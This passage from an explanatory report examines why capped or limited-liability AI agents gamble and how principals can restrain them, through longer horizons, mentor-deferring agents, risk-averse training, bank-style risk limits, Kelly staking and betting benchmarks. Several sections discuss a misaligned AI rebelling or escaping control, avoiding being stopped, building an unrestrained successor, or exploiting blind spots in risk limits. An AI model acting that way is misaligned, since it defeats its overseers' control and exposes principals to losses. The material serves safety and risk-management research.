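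By a rough calculation, asking for detail becomes better than giving an extreme answer when the assistant has more than about 180 rounds left. One successful extreme answer raises its budget from 10 to 20, whereas asking for detail takes ten rounds to do the same. The assistant could have earned about 7 in each of the nine extra rounds, so it gives up about 63 by being cautious. The extreme answer carries a 5% chance of losing all later income, an expected loss of about 0.35 for every round remaining. That loss reaches 63 at about 180 rounds, which fits the switch between 100 and 200 rounds that the researchers found.

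For a principal who can set the planning horizon, this remedy needs no extra money and no knowledge of which action is dangerous. But it may not produce the behaviour the principal wants. With a budget of 10, the extreme answer is less likely than the moderate one to end the conversation, so a longer future makes it more attractive than the moderate one. Asking for detail is the only action that eventually replaces the extreme answer. The protection also fades as the run nears its end, unless the agent expects to carry on afterwards. A longer future also gives the agent more to lose from being stopped, and so a stronger reason to avoid it.

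### Keeping a large loss in the agent's beliefs

An agent may also be cautious because it believes a very large loss is possible, even if it has never suffered one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a design for such an agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose.

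Unlike the assistant, this agent has no budget that limits how much of the loss it counts. If it gives probability *p* to receiving −*L* from now on, the value it expects is at most

1 − (*L* + 1)*p*

When its expected value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor, either a trusted person or a trusted AI policy. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor, less often over time, to learn strategies it would not have tried alone.

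Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results. One, their capability theorem, is that the agent eventually performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost every step. The number of exceptions grows at most slightly faster than the two-thirds power of the run's length, so the limit is about a hundred times higher for a run a thousand times longer. Meanwhile, the agent consults its mentors on a shrinking share of steps.

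The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The agent gives some weight to every world that a computer program could simulate. For any event, these include worlds that match everything observed so far but in which the agent receives −*L* forever once the event occurs. No evidence can rule out such a world until the event has happened, and the simpler the event is to describe, the more weight the agent gives to that world. So if *L* is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy will never be the first to cause a given simple event, although a mentor might. Each extra bit in the event's shortest description doubles the *L* required.

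The proofs make few assumptions about the environment, and the principal does not have to list the disasters in advance. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, which is the main practical obstacle, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. They also note that the agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may avoid achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It could also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

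The method also conflicts with a reward floor. If the designer clips the score at −1, a score of −*L* becomes −1 and gives the agent no extra reason for caution. Because the safety theorem covers only new events, it offers little protection against a familiar gamble whose excess loss never enters the agent's reward. The assistant could go on giving extreme answers if its users had been very dissatisfied before and its only penalty was losing the conversation.

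### Making the agent itself risk-averse

Developers could instead train the agent to prefer a safe, modest gain to a gamble, as Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Their main concern is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to escape human control because it has nothing to lose. They suggest paying AIs to cooperate, and training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before so that small payments are enough.

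The report recommends constant absolute risk aversion. An agent of this kind values a sum *x* at

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*αx*)

where *α* sets the degree of caution. Its attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it already has. With *α* = 0.01 per dollar, it treats an even chance of $100 or nothing as worth about $38.

Suppose such an AI has no money and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. A risk-neutral AI would want at least half of everything it could seize. The risk-averse AI would accept just under $400 if it thought the developer was 51% likely to pay. At 49%, no payment would be large enough, because *u* has a ceiling and more money barely raises it. Whether the AI accepts depends much more on its trust in the offer than on the size of the payment.

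Risk aversion doesn't fix every problem a cap creates. With a budget of 10, the assistant's extreme answer offers better odds of the same payoffs as the moderate one, so any agent that prefers more to less will choose it, however cautious it is. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with $1 would need an *α* of about 0.33 to prefer the silver coin. An *α* of 0.01 makes an agent cautious when hundreds of dollars are at stake, but leaves it almost risk-neutral about ten.

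Forethought accepts that these bargains would fail with an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning, but expects earlier, weaker systems to be less sure. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that cautious AIs would then rebel only when nobody could stop them, so there would be no "warning shots" (failed rebellions that alert people to the danger). The reply is that a paid AI could reveal its misalignment without doing any damage. That would be a better way to find out, but a confession made for money might convince fewer people than an actual rebellion attempt.

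A cautious AI may also rebel if it sees its developers as the main threat to its resources, because taking control may then look like the safe choice. Steady payments weaken that motive, because rebelling would put the AI's next few hundred dollars at risk, and it cares about little beyond them. Whether the payments are enough to prevent rebellion depends on how likely the AI thinks a rebellion is to succeed.

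All of this assumes that caution learned in training carries over to new situations. Developers can realistically train agents only on small stakes, but the most important decisions involve enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the safe option in 2.45% of gambles with astronomically high stakes. After training on low-stakes examples, it did so about 65% of the time, and the best method reached 67%. This is a large improvement, but the model still didn't choose the safe option in about a third of the gambles, so the training is a weak safeguard against catastrophe.

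Training on a description of the desired character may work better than training on examples, at least for some models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained models to behave as if those statements were always in their instructions. When they changed the test format, for instance by asking for a tool call or removing the list of options, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the intended action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example gambles. With two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better.

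Some models took too much risk and others were too cautious. When the researchers removed the list of options, models trained on examples often put their whole budget on the gamble. One of the character-trained Gemma models was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

As a side effect, character training also made all four models more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards. A capped agent that cares less about later rewards effectively has a shorter horizon, so it has more reason to gamble when its budget is low. The researchers measured this preference with a questionnaire, however, so it may not carry over to how the models act as agents.

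## Choosing a risk limit that still restrains a capped agent

A principal who cannot change what the agent wants can still limit the risk it takes. Banks do this by using a formula to turn the possible outcomes of a trader's position into a single measure of risk, which the trader must keep below a threshold. Limits based on the two most common formulas restrain many of the gambles that a loss cap encourages. But in standard market models, they don't stop a trader with limited liability from taking positions that risk rare but enormous losses.

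### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk and expected shortfall both concern the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in its definitions for bank regulation, defines value at risk as the worst loss expected at a chosen confidence level, and expected shortfall as the average of the losses larger than that.

Suppose a position has 100 equally likely outcomes, six of which are losses: $10, $20, $30, $40, $60 and $100. Five outcomes are worse than a $10 loss, so the value at risk at the 5% level is $10. The expected shortfall is the average of those five losses, $50. If the worst loss grew from $100 to $1,000, the value at risk would still be $10, but the expected shortfall would rise to $230. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) recount in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* that bank regulators replaced value at risk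 with expected shortfall in their market risk rules for this reason.

A limit on expected shortfall restrains simple gambles. A fair coin toss to win or lose *s* has an expected shortfall of *s*, so a $1 million limit keeps the stake to at most $1 million, however little of the loss the agent would bear. Expected shortfall is never smaller than the average loss, so the limit also prevents bets that lose more than $1 million on average. It is weakest against bets that are profitable on average but occasionally disastrous.

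### Selling insurance against rare events

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study a trader who cares less about each extra dollar of loss as losses grow. A trader with limited liability is the extreme case. They assume a complete market, where the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a known price, and prove that neither kind of limit lowers the best expected utility (the average value the trader places on the outcomes) that the trader can approach. The result covers the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, if the stock's expected return differs from the safe interest rate.

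The trader gets around the limit by selling insurance against very rare events. Investors fear crashes, so they pay more for protection than the true probability of a crash justifies. Let *p* be the true probability of an event and *q* the higher probability implied by the market price. If we ignore interest, a trader who promises to pay *M* if the event happens receives a premium of *qM*.

Now suppose the principal limits expected shortfall to *L* over the worst fraction *a* of outcomes. If the event is rarer than *a*, the payout adds *pM*/*a* to the shortfall, so the trader can promise at most *aL*/*p*. The largest premium is therefore

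*a* × *L* × (*q*/*p*)

With *L* = $1 million, *a* = 5% and an implied probability of 1%, the trader could sell the following.

| True probability | Implied probability ÷ true probability | Largest payout | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $500 million | $5 million |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |

All three positions have the same measured shortfall of $1 million. The ratio has no upper bound in the Black–Scholes model, so the premium has none either.

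This formula understates the problem because it leaves the premium out of the shortfall. If the trader still holds the premium when the event happens, it offsets part of the loss. The largest premium the limit allows is then *aLr*/(1 − *ar*), where *r* is the ratio *q*/*p*. A ratio of 10 allows a premium of $1 million, and a ratio of 19 allows $19 million. At a ratio of 20, which is 1/*a*, the limit no longer caps the premium. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) proves that this is the exact threshold in a complete market.

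The trader also has to be willing to risk the disaster. In the 2017 proof, the trader makes a fixed gain in nearly every outcome and takes a huge loss in the rest. As the loss becomes rarer, it also becomes larger, which keeps the shortfall at its limit, but the risk matters less and less to the trader. If a loss of *x* feels like √*x*, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 counts as 1, while a 0.01% chance of losing $1 million counts as only 0.1, although both cost $100 on average.

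Value at risk is even weaker, because it doesn't count losses with a probability below *a*. Limiting it can increase extreme losses even with an ordinary cautious trader. Armstrong and Brigo cite earlier work by Basak and Shapiro in which a trader forced to reduce moderate losses does so by accepting larger extreme ones.

Unlike the golden coin, these trades make money on average. In the first row of the table, the trader collects $500,000 for a promise that costs $50,000 on average, so a principal who cared only about averages would approve. The trades harm a principal who could not survive a $50 million loss, or the customers left unpaid.

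The Black–Scholes result also depends on very rare events. A stock's Sharpe ratio is its expected return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of its return. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over one year, the model gives a ratio of 10 for a crash with a probability of about one in 600,000. A ratio of 20 requires a crash with a probability below one in a billion. No one can estimate such probabilities reliably, so the theorem matters in practice mainly where market prices or errors in the risk model produce high ratios for more common events.

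### Why scaling defeats the limit

Expected shortfall is proportional to the size of a position, a property called positive homogeneity. A position with no measured risk therefore still has none when the trader makes it a thousand times larger. The property seems fair, though, because a firm twice as large gets a limit twice as large.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, but the price of cover against it implies a probability of 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Selling $1 million of cover earns $25,000, and the payouts add $20,000 to the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The measured shortfall is therefore −$5,000, which counts as a safety cushion. Selling $1 billion of cover gives a cushion of $5 million, so the larger position appears safer.

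Armstrong and Brigo call such a position a *ρ*-arbitrage, where *ρ* is the risk measure. The position costs nothing to enter, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. They prove that a proportional limit of this kind fails to restrain a risk-neutral trader with limited liability exactly when the market contains a *ρ*-arbitrage. In such a market, reducing the limit from $1 million to $1,000 still does not restrain the trader.

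*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) finds that even without limited liability, the risk limit can become ineffective in ordinary portfolio selection when the Sharpe ratio is too high. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, add that a proportional risk measure can prevent this in every market only if it is as strict as a limit on the worst possible loss. They consider that impractical and propose a modified expected shortfall that is about as easy to compute as the standard version but is sensitive to large losses.

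The limit must be sensitive to large losses. Herdegen and colleagues define this as making any position that can lose money unacceptable once it is large enough. Expected shortfall does this for bets with an average gain of zero or less, including the coin toss, but not for profitable bets. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025) prove in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* that maximising utility under a risk limit is well-posed in every market only if the utility or the limit is sensitive to large losses. The limit must therefore have this property when the agent's objective is capped, because a capped objective does not.

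### Penalising large losses more than proportionally

One solution is to limit the average of a penalty that grows faster than the loss. Armstrong and Brigo do this with a limit on expected concave utility. Gains score zero, and a loss of *x* scores −*x*^*γ*, where *γ* is greater than 1. The principal requires the average score to stay above a chosen level.

With *γ* = 2, the penalty is the square of the loss, so doubling a position quadruples its measured risk. In the insurance table, moving from the first row to the second leaves the expected shortfall unchanged but raises the average squared loss tenfold, from 2.5 to 25 (with losses in millions of dollars and the premium excluded).

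The proof also gives a bound on what the trader can raise by selling losses. If the average squared loss may not exceed *B*, the trader can raise at most

√*B* × √(average of (*q*/*p*)²)

where *q*/*p* is the ratio for each possible outcome, weighted by its true probability. In the Black–Scholes example with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the second factor is about 1.13. A trader whose limit equals the square of $1 million can therefore raise no more than $1.13 million, compared with an unlimited amount under expected shortfall.

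Even a mild penalty can be enough to restrain the agent. Armstrong and Brigo show that in a market with a finite number of assets, any *γ* above 1 works unless the market offers a true arbitrage, which is a chance of profit with no cost and no possible loss. The principal still has to choose *γ* and the limit. In a shorter article, *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, they say that both should reflect the preferences of whoever bears the risk, but they don't work out how.

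A drawback is that splitting a position among several agents reduces the total penalty. If ten agents each take a tenth of a position, the average squared loss per agent falls to a hundredth of the original, and the total falls to a tenth. Risk theorists once defended proportional measures partly because other rules might encourage a firm to break itself up. Armstrong and Brigo find that argument less persuasive since the financial crisis, and think that larger institutions should face stricter limits. But running ten copies of a software agent costs little, so a principal should apply the limit to their combined position.

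### Reapplying the limit throughout trading

So far the limit has applied only to the final outcome. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies at every moment. The risk manager assumes the trader will hold the current position for a short period and requires the value at risk or expected shortfall over that period to stay below a fixed amount.

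For a trader who can hold only a stock and a safe asset, this works if the stock's Sharpe ratio is below a certain threshold. The threshold depends on the length of the period and the percentage level of the risk measure, but not on the permitted loss. For expected shortfall at the 1% level, a period of 30 trading days and no interest, the threshold is about 7.7. The stock in the paper's numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, so the condition is easy to meet.

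The limit works because it caps the size of the position. To reproduce the rare-disaster payoff by trading the stock, the trader might have to hold an enormous amount of it near the deadline, which the limit forbids. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an effective limit of this kind is equivalent to a cap on the amount invested. A principal could therefore impose that cap directly, without estimating the shortfall.

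The trader still has an incentive to gamble within the cap. When the stock offers no extra return, the trader's best strategy is to invest the maximum whenever the portfolio is below a certain value and nothing when it is above that value. In a numerical example where the stock did offer an extra return, a cautious manager was worse off than with no trading once the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of the starting capital.

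The protection disappears again if the trader can buy and sell options freely. The trader can hold an option position that satisfies the limit today but carries a small chance of a huge loss. If the market moves and the position approaches the limit, the trader can defer the loss by switching to another position that satisfies the limit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest applying the concave-utility limit at every moment instead.

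### Which assumptions hold for a software agent

Few agents operate in a complete market, and the theorem can fail without one. Armstrong and Brigo consider a case where returns follow a normal distribution and the trader can only combine the assets themselves. They calculate that an expected shortfall limit at the 1% level would fail to restrain the trader only if the Sharpe ratio were at least 2.665, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less.

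The limit can also fail in an incomplete market. The same paper tests real bid and ask prices for options on the S&P 500, a US share index, over five days in February 2014. It uses two models of the index, one with volatility that changes over time and one fitted to the option prices. Under both models, a portfolio that defeats expected shortfall existed on all five days, even when the measure covered only the worst 0.4% of outcomes, so a limit at the usual 1% or 5% level would also have failed. The exact figures varied between runs of the first model, and the test assumed that traders could buy any quantity at the quoted price.

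Outside finance, an agent would need only one repeatable way to gain now by accepting a rare loss later. For example, a purchasing agent might get a discount on every order by waiving the supplier's liability for serious defects. The size of the business would limit how many orders the agent could place, but the losses could still be far larger than the principal expects.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the true odds. The limit is no safer when they don't, because risk is measured using the model's odds. If the insurance table's 1% market estimate is right, rather than the model's 0.1%, the first position has a true shortfall of $10 million, not $1 million, and no longer makes money on average. A model built only from past data assigns zero probability to an event that has never happened, so the agent can sell insurance against it without using any of its risk limit. An agent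 that searches for profitable actions with low measured risk will tend to find such errors even if it doesn't understand them.

Some evidence suggests that learned agents don't always exploit the gap. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) responds to a claim that in complete markets, agents trained to reduce a measured risk also add speculative trades that the measure misses. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) tested this with agents trained to minimise expected shortfall at the 5% level, isolating the difference between each agent's trades and those of a standard hedging rule. If that difference were speculation that the measure misses, its measured shortfall would be zero or less. It was between 1.58 and 1.78 at every level of trading costs tested. This is reassuring about agents whose only goal is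 to reduce risk, but a capped agent that seeks profit has much more reason to look for the gap.

The easiest assumption for a principal to remove is unlimited position size. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes agents that trade in prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event occurs. Code outside the agent's prompt checks every order against caps on the single trade, on all open positions together, and on related contracts about the same event. The cap on related contracts prevents the agent from building one large bet out of many small ones. If the agent must also pay its maximum possible loss in advance, the cap on all open positions limits the worst-case loss without any estimate of the odds.

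The same system closes a position once its loss passes a set fraction of its cost, and blocks new positions after the portfolio's value falls far enough. Both rules, like other forced stops that check only after a loss has happened, act too late when a rare event moves the price in a single jump.

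## Setting the size of each stake

An agent with a capped position size still has to choose how much to stake below the cap. A run of oversized stakes can ruin it even when the odds are in its favour. The best-known rule is the Kelly stake, the fraction of the bankroll that gives the fastest long-run growth. This rule suits an agent with favourable odds and no deadline, but an agent with losing odds and a target to reach does best with much larger stakes.

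### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent stakes a fraction *f* of its bankroll on each of a series of even-money bets and wins each one with probability *p*. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series, the agent wins close to a fraction *p* of its bets, so the logarithm of the bankroll grows per bet by about

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

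This growth rate peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when

*p* / (1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)

The solution is *f* = 2*p* − 1, so an agent that wins 60% of the time should stake 20% of its bankroll. If a bet wins *r* dollars per dollar staked, the same steps give

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

The top of this fraction is the edge, the average profit per dollar staked. The 60% bet has an edge of 20 cents. A bet that pays 4 to 1 and wins 24% of the time has the same edge, but its Kelly stake is only 5% because it loses much more often. If the edge is zero or negative, the rule is not to bet.

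The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. The third column assumes exactly 60 wins, the typical result.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Bankroll after 60 wins | Average bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Each bet multiplies the average bankroll by 1 + 0.2*f*, which increases with the stake, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. Over ten bets, this agent has a 0.6% chance of winning them all and multiplying its bankroll by 1,024, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Its average final bankroll is 6.2 times its starting bankroll. The agent bears all its losses here, so limited liability does not contribute to this result.

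*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) restates the main argument for the Kelly stake. With probability one, an agent that uses it eventually pulls ahead of an agent that stakes any other fixed fraction, and the ratio between their bankrolls grows without limit. But after 100 of the 60% bets, an agent staking 20% still has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of one staking 10%.

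### What a logarithmic objective does about ruin

The Kelly stake maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll. On this scale, doubling the bankroll and halving it cancel out. The logarithm also falls without limit as the bankroll approaches zero, so any chance of ruin gives a bet a value of minus infinity, whatever the prize. The exponential utility that Forethought recommends for risk-averse AIs gives ruin a finite value, so a good enough gamble can still justify the risk.

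A logarithmic objective would stop the agent from gambling in the coin game, where a silver coin pays $1 and a golden coin wins or loses $10. With $10 or less, the agent refuses the golden coin because it could lose everything. With more than $10, the agent would bear the full loss despite the cap, and the golden coin is riskier than silver and has a lower average payoff. The agent therefore takes silver in every round, however many rounds the game has.

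If every available action carries even a small chance of ruin, they all have a value of minus infinity and the objective cannot rank them. The objective also treats a loss that exactly empties the bankroll as no better than one a hundred times larger, so it gives the agent no guidance on reducing losses beyond the bankroll when some risk of ruin is unavoidable.

A training algorithm cannot use an infinite penalty for ruin, and replacing it with a finite floor may restore the incentive to stake everything. For a single even-money bet that wins 70% of the time, the Kelly stake is 40% of the bankroll, which raises the bankroll's logarithm by 0.082 on average. Staking everything raises it by ln 2, or 0.693, after a win. If the penalty for ruin is floored at −1, staking everything has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.693 − 0.3 = 0.185, more than twice that of the Kelly stake.

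The designer must also decide whose bankroll goes into the formula. If a firm with $1 million gives an agent $1,000, a Kelly stake based on the $1,000 is more cautious than the firm needs, because losing the whole $1,000 would not ruin it. Agents that share an account can instead stake too much. If five agents each stake 20% of the same account on the same match, they have staked all of it.

### Staking less than Kelly

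The formula assumes the odds are known, and overestimating the odds of winning does more harm than underestimating them. Staking half the Kelly fraction on the 60% bet reduces the growth rate by about a quarter, but staking double eliminates growth. Many bettors therefore use fractional Kelly, which multiplies the Kelly stake by a fixed number below one.

Suppose an agent believes that it wins 60% of the time. Its growth rate per bet depends on the true figure as follows.

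| True chance of winning | Full Kelly (20%) | Half Kelly (10%) | Quarter Kelly (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 55% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% | −0.1% |

An overestimate of five percentage points is enough to eliminate the growth from full Kelly, while half Kelly still produces growth. If the agent has no edge, betting a smaller fraction only slows the decline.

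*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes the Kelly rule as fragile to estimation error and reports that most implementations stake only a fraction of the amount it recommends. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter of that amount because its win probability is an estimate. By contrast, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) applied full Kelly staking to AI models' forecasts, treating each model's disagreement with the market price as a real edge. For many models, one large enough loss emptied the bankroll, for a return of −100%.

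### Limiting the drawdown

An agent that bets the full Kelly stake should expect deep losses along the way, even if it knows the odds perfectly. Busseti and colleagues define drawdown as the largest fall below the starting bankroll, and look for stakes that keep the chance of a given drawdown below a chosen level. The exact problem is hard to solve in general, so they use a stricter condition that is easy to check.

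Let *R* be the factor by which one bet multiplies the bankroll. Suppose the principal wants the bankroll to have less than a probability *β* of ever falling below a fraction *α* of its starting value. It is enough that

E[*R*^−*λ*] ≤ 1, where *λ* = ln *β* / ln *α*

The negative power gives heavy weight to outcomes that shrink the bankroll, and a larger *λ* gives them more. The condition also limits every other drawdown, because it keeps the chance of ever falling below any fraction *a* below *a*^*λ*.

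For example, a principal might require the chance of ever losing more than 30% to stay below 10%. That makes *λ* about 6.46, and any stake that meets the condition then also has at most about a 1.1% chance of ever losing half. On the 60% bet, the largest such stake is about 5.4%, roughly a quarter of the Kelly stake.

| Stake on the 60% bet | Growth rate per bet | Upper limit on the chance of ever losing half |
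|---|---|---|
| 20% (full Kelly) | 2.0% | 50% |
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 5.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

In the simulations of Busseti and colleagues, these limits were reasonably close to the actual risk. For a single bet with two outcomes, their method gives the same result as fractional Kelly, but it also gives the principal the fraction to use. With several bets at once, it can also shift money between them, which achieved more growth than fractional Kelly for the same drawdown risk. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) adapts the condition to sports betting, where a bettor may spread money over many outcomes.

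The guarantee depends on the odds being right. If the 60% bet wins only half the time, an agent that keeps staking 5.4% is certain to lose more than 30% eventually.

Grossman and Zhou (1993) studied a stricter rule in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*. Their investor's wealth must never fall below a set fraction of its highest level so far, and the best policy is to invest in proportion to the surplus above that floor. Suppose the floor is 70% of the peak and an agent stakes 20% of its surplus. With $100 at the peak, the surplus is $30 and the stake is $6. If the agent loses that stake, the surplus falls to $24 and the next stake to $4.80. Ten such losses in a row would leave the agent with about $73, still above the $70 floor.

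This floor holds whatever the true odds are, as long as no bet can lose more than its stake. The stakes also shrink smoothly as the agent nears its limit, so it never reaches a point where one more loss would end the run and someone else would bear any loss beyond the limit. But an agent close to its floor can do very little and may need a long time to recover. If the smallest possible stake is larger than the surplus, the agent has to stop.

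### When bold stakes are best

Suppose instead that an agent starts with $25, succeeds if it reaches $100 and fails if it goes broke. It can make even-money bets, each with a 45% chance of winning. It gets no credit for finishing with $90 and cannot lose more than its $25.

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Dubins and Savage prove that no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target in such a game than bold play, in which the agent always stakes everything it has, or only what it needs to reach the target if that is less. An agent that starts with $25 must then win twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.45² = 20.25%.

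With a constant stake, the chance of growing from *i* stakes to *N* stakes before going broke is

((*q*/*p*)^*i* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*N* − 1)

where *q* = 1 − *p*. The results are much worse for small stakes when the odds are unfavourable, and much better when they are favourable.

| Stake | Success with a 45% chance per bet | Success with a 55% chance per bet |
|---|---|---|
| $1 each time | 0.00003% | 99.3% |
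| Bold play | 20.25% | 30.25% |

With a 45% chance of winning each bet, the agent loses an average of 10 cents for every dollar it stakes, so it does best by staking as little as possible in total. Bold play stakes $25, then $50 if the first bet wins, for an average total stake of $47.50 and an average loss of $4.75. An agent that bets $1 at a time stakes about $250 in total and almost always goes broke, succeeding about three times in ten million.

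A limit on each bet can therefore increase an agent's losses. If an agent with losing odds plays until it reaches its target or goes broke, reducing the maximum bet to $1 raises its average loss from $4.75 to almost the full $25. The limit slows the losses, which gives a supervisor time to step in, but it reduces them only if the supervisor stops the agent.

Small stakes also take time. At 55%, the agent staking $1 needs an average of about 740 bets to finish. If it has time for only two bets, bold play is the only way to reach $100, even though the odds are in its favour. A principal who sets an ambitious target and a short deadline therefore gives the agent a reason to gamble, regardless of who pays for the losses.

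### Free stakes under the same limit

Real agents may not follow either strategy. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiments, every bet lost money on average and the models had no outside target to reach, so the best stake was zero. Yet the models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes, even when the maximum bet was the same.

The average bankruptcy rates for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash under each arrangement were as follows.

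| Maximum bet | Must stake the maximum | Free to stake less | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 37.3 |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | 22.0 |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | 45.3 |

Being allowed to stake less than the limit made bankruptcy more likely at every limit. With a $70 limit, GPT-4o-mini staked only $21 on average when it could choose, but it always bet again after its first loss. When it had to stake the full $70, it never bet again after a first loss. It also refused to play most of those games, so part of the difference in bankruptcy rates comes from games that never began.

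The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, because it played every game in both arrangements at that limit. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with compulsory stakes and 62% with free ones. When it could choose, it staked less per round but played twice as many rounds, so it staked $282 per game instead of $188. When Lee and colleagues compared games up to the same total amount staked, the gap narrowed, but free stakes still led to more bankruptcies in all 24 comparisons.

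These differences depend heavily on the prompt. The test used the fullest prompt, which told the model to set its own target and maximise its reward, hinted at a hidden pattern, and gave the payout and the odds. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either arrangement.

Llama 3.1 8B's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% once it could change its stake every round. The other freedoms made little difference. The rate was 2% when the experimenters chose the $70 stake themselves, and 80% when they raised the limit from $70 to the whole balance.

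The models also departed furthest from Kelly staking after a loss. A Kelly bettor whose odds haven't changed stakes the same share of the bankroll after a loss, and so fewer dollars. Across the six models, the share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss when they could choose the stake. It rose by 10% when the stake was fixed at $10, only because $10 was a larger share of a smaller balance.

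In a second task, the models could stop or choose among three gambles that all lost 10% on average but differed in risk. Telling them to set their own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they chose the riskiest gamble more often. Bold play would explain why an agent with a fixed target prefers riskier gambles, but not why the models often raised their target during the game, which removed the natural point at which to stop.

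A limit on each bet is still useful. In the same task, when the models had to bet the maximum, lowering it from $70 to $10 cut the bankruptcy rate from 46.5% to 5.8%. But such a limit mainly controls how quickly an agent can lose, and its total loss also depends on how often it bets. A principal should therefore also limit the total amount staked or lost over the run. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that, after a loss, the wrapper should block any increase in the share of the bankroll staked unless the agent can point to better odds, though they did not test the rule in this form.

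### Staking over a whole season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether models can find good bets as well as size them. It gave five leading models a simulated bankroll of £100,000 and took them through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. The models had decades of match data, detailed player statistics and bookmakers' odds. They wrote their own forecasting code and had to bet at least a penny on each of 120 matchdays.

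After each matchday, the reward is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll:

reward = ln(bankroll after ÷ bankroll before)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one, so the Kelly strategy maximises the expected total. The test used the reward only to score the models, not to train them.

Each model played the season five times, and all five models lost money on average.

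| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 ended in ruin. The average return is a lenient summary, because a good run can offset a ruinous one. Under the benchmark's own logarithmic reward, a single ruined run makes a model's average minus infinity, so only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have a finite score.

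The main cause of the losses was poor forecasting. If the odds include no bookmaker's margin, an agent that follows the Kelly rule has a growth rate of

*D*(truth, market) − *D*(truth, agent)

where *D* measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. A good forecaster still loses money if the market is better. On the bets they placed, all five models were less accurate than the market, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made a profit harder still. For a bettor with no edge, the Kelly stake is zero. One GPT-5.4 run reached roughly that conclusion during the season and cut its bets to pennies.

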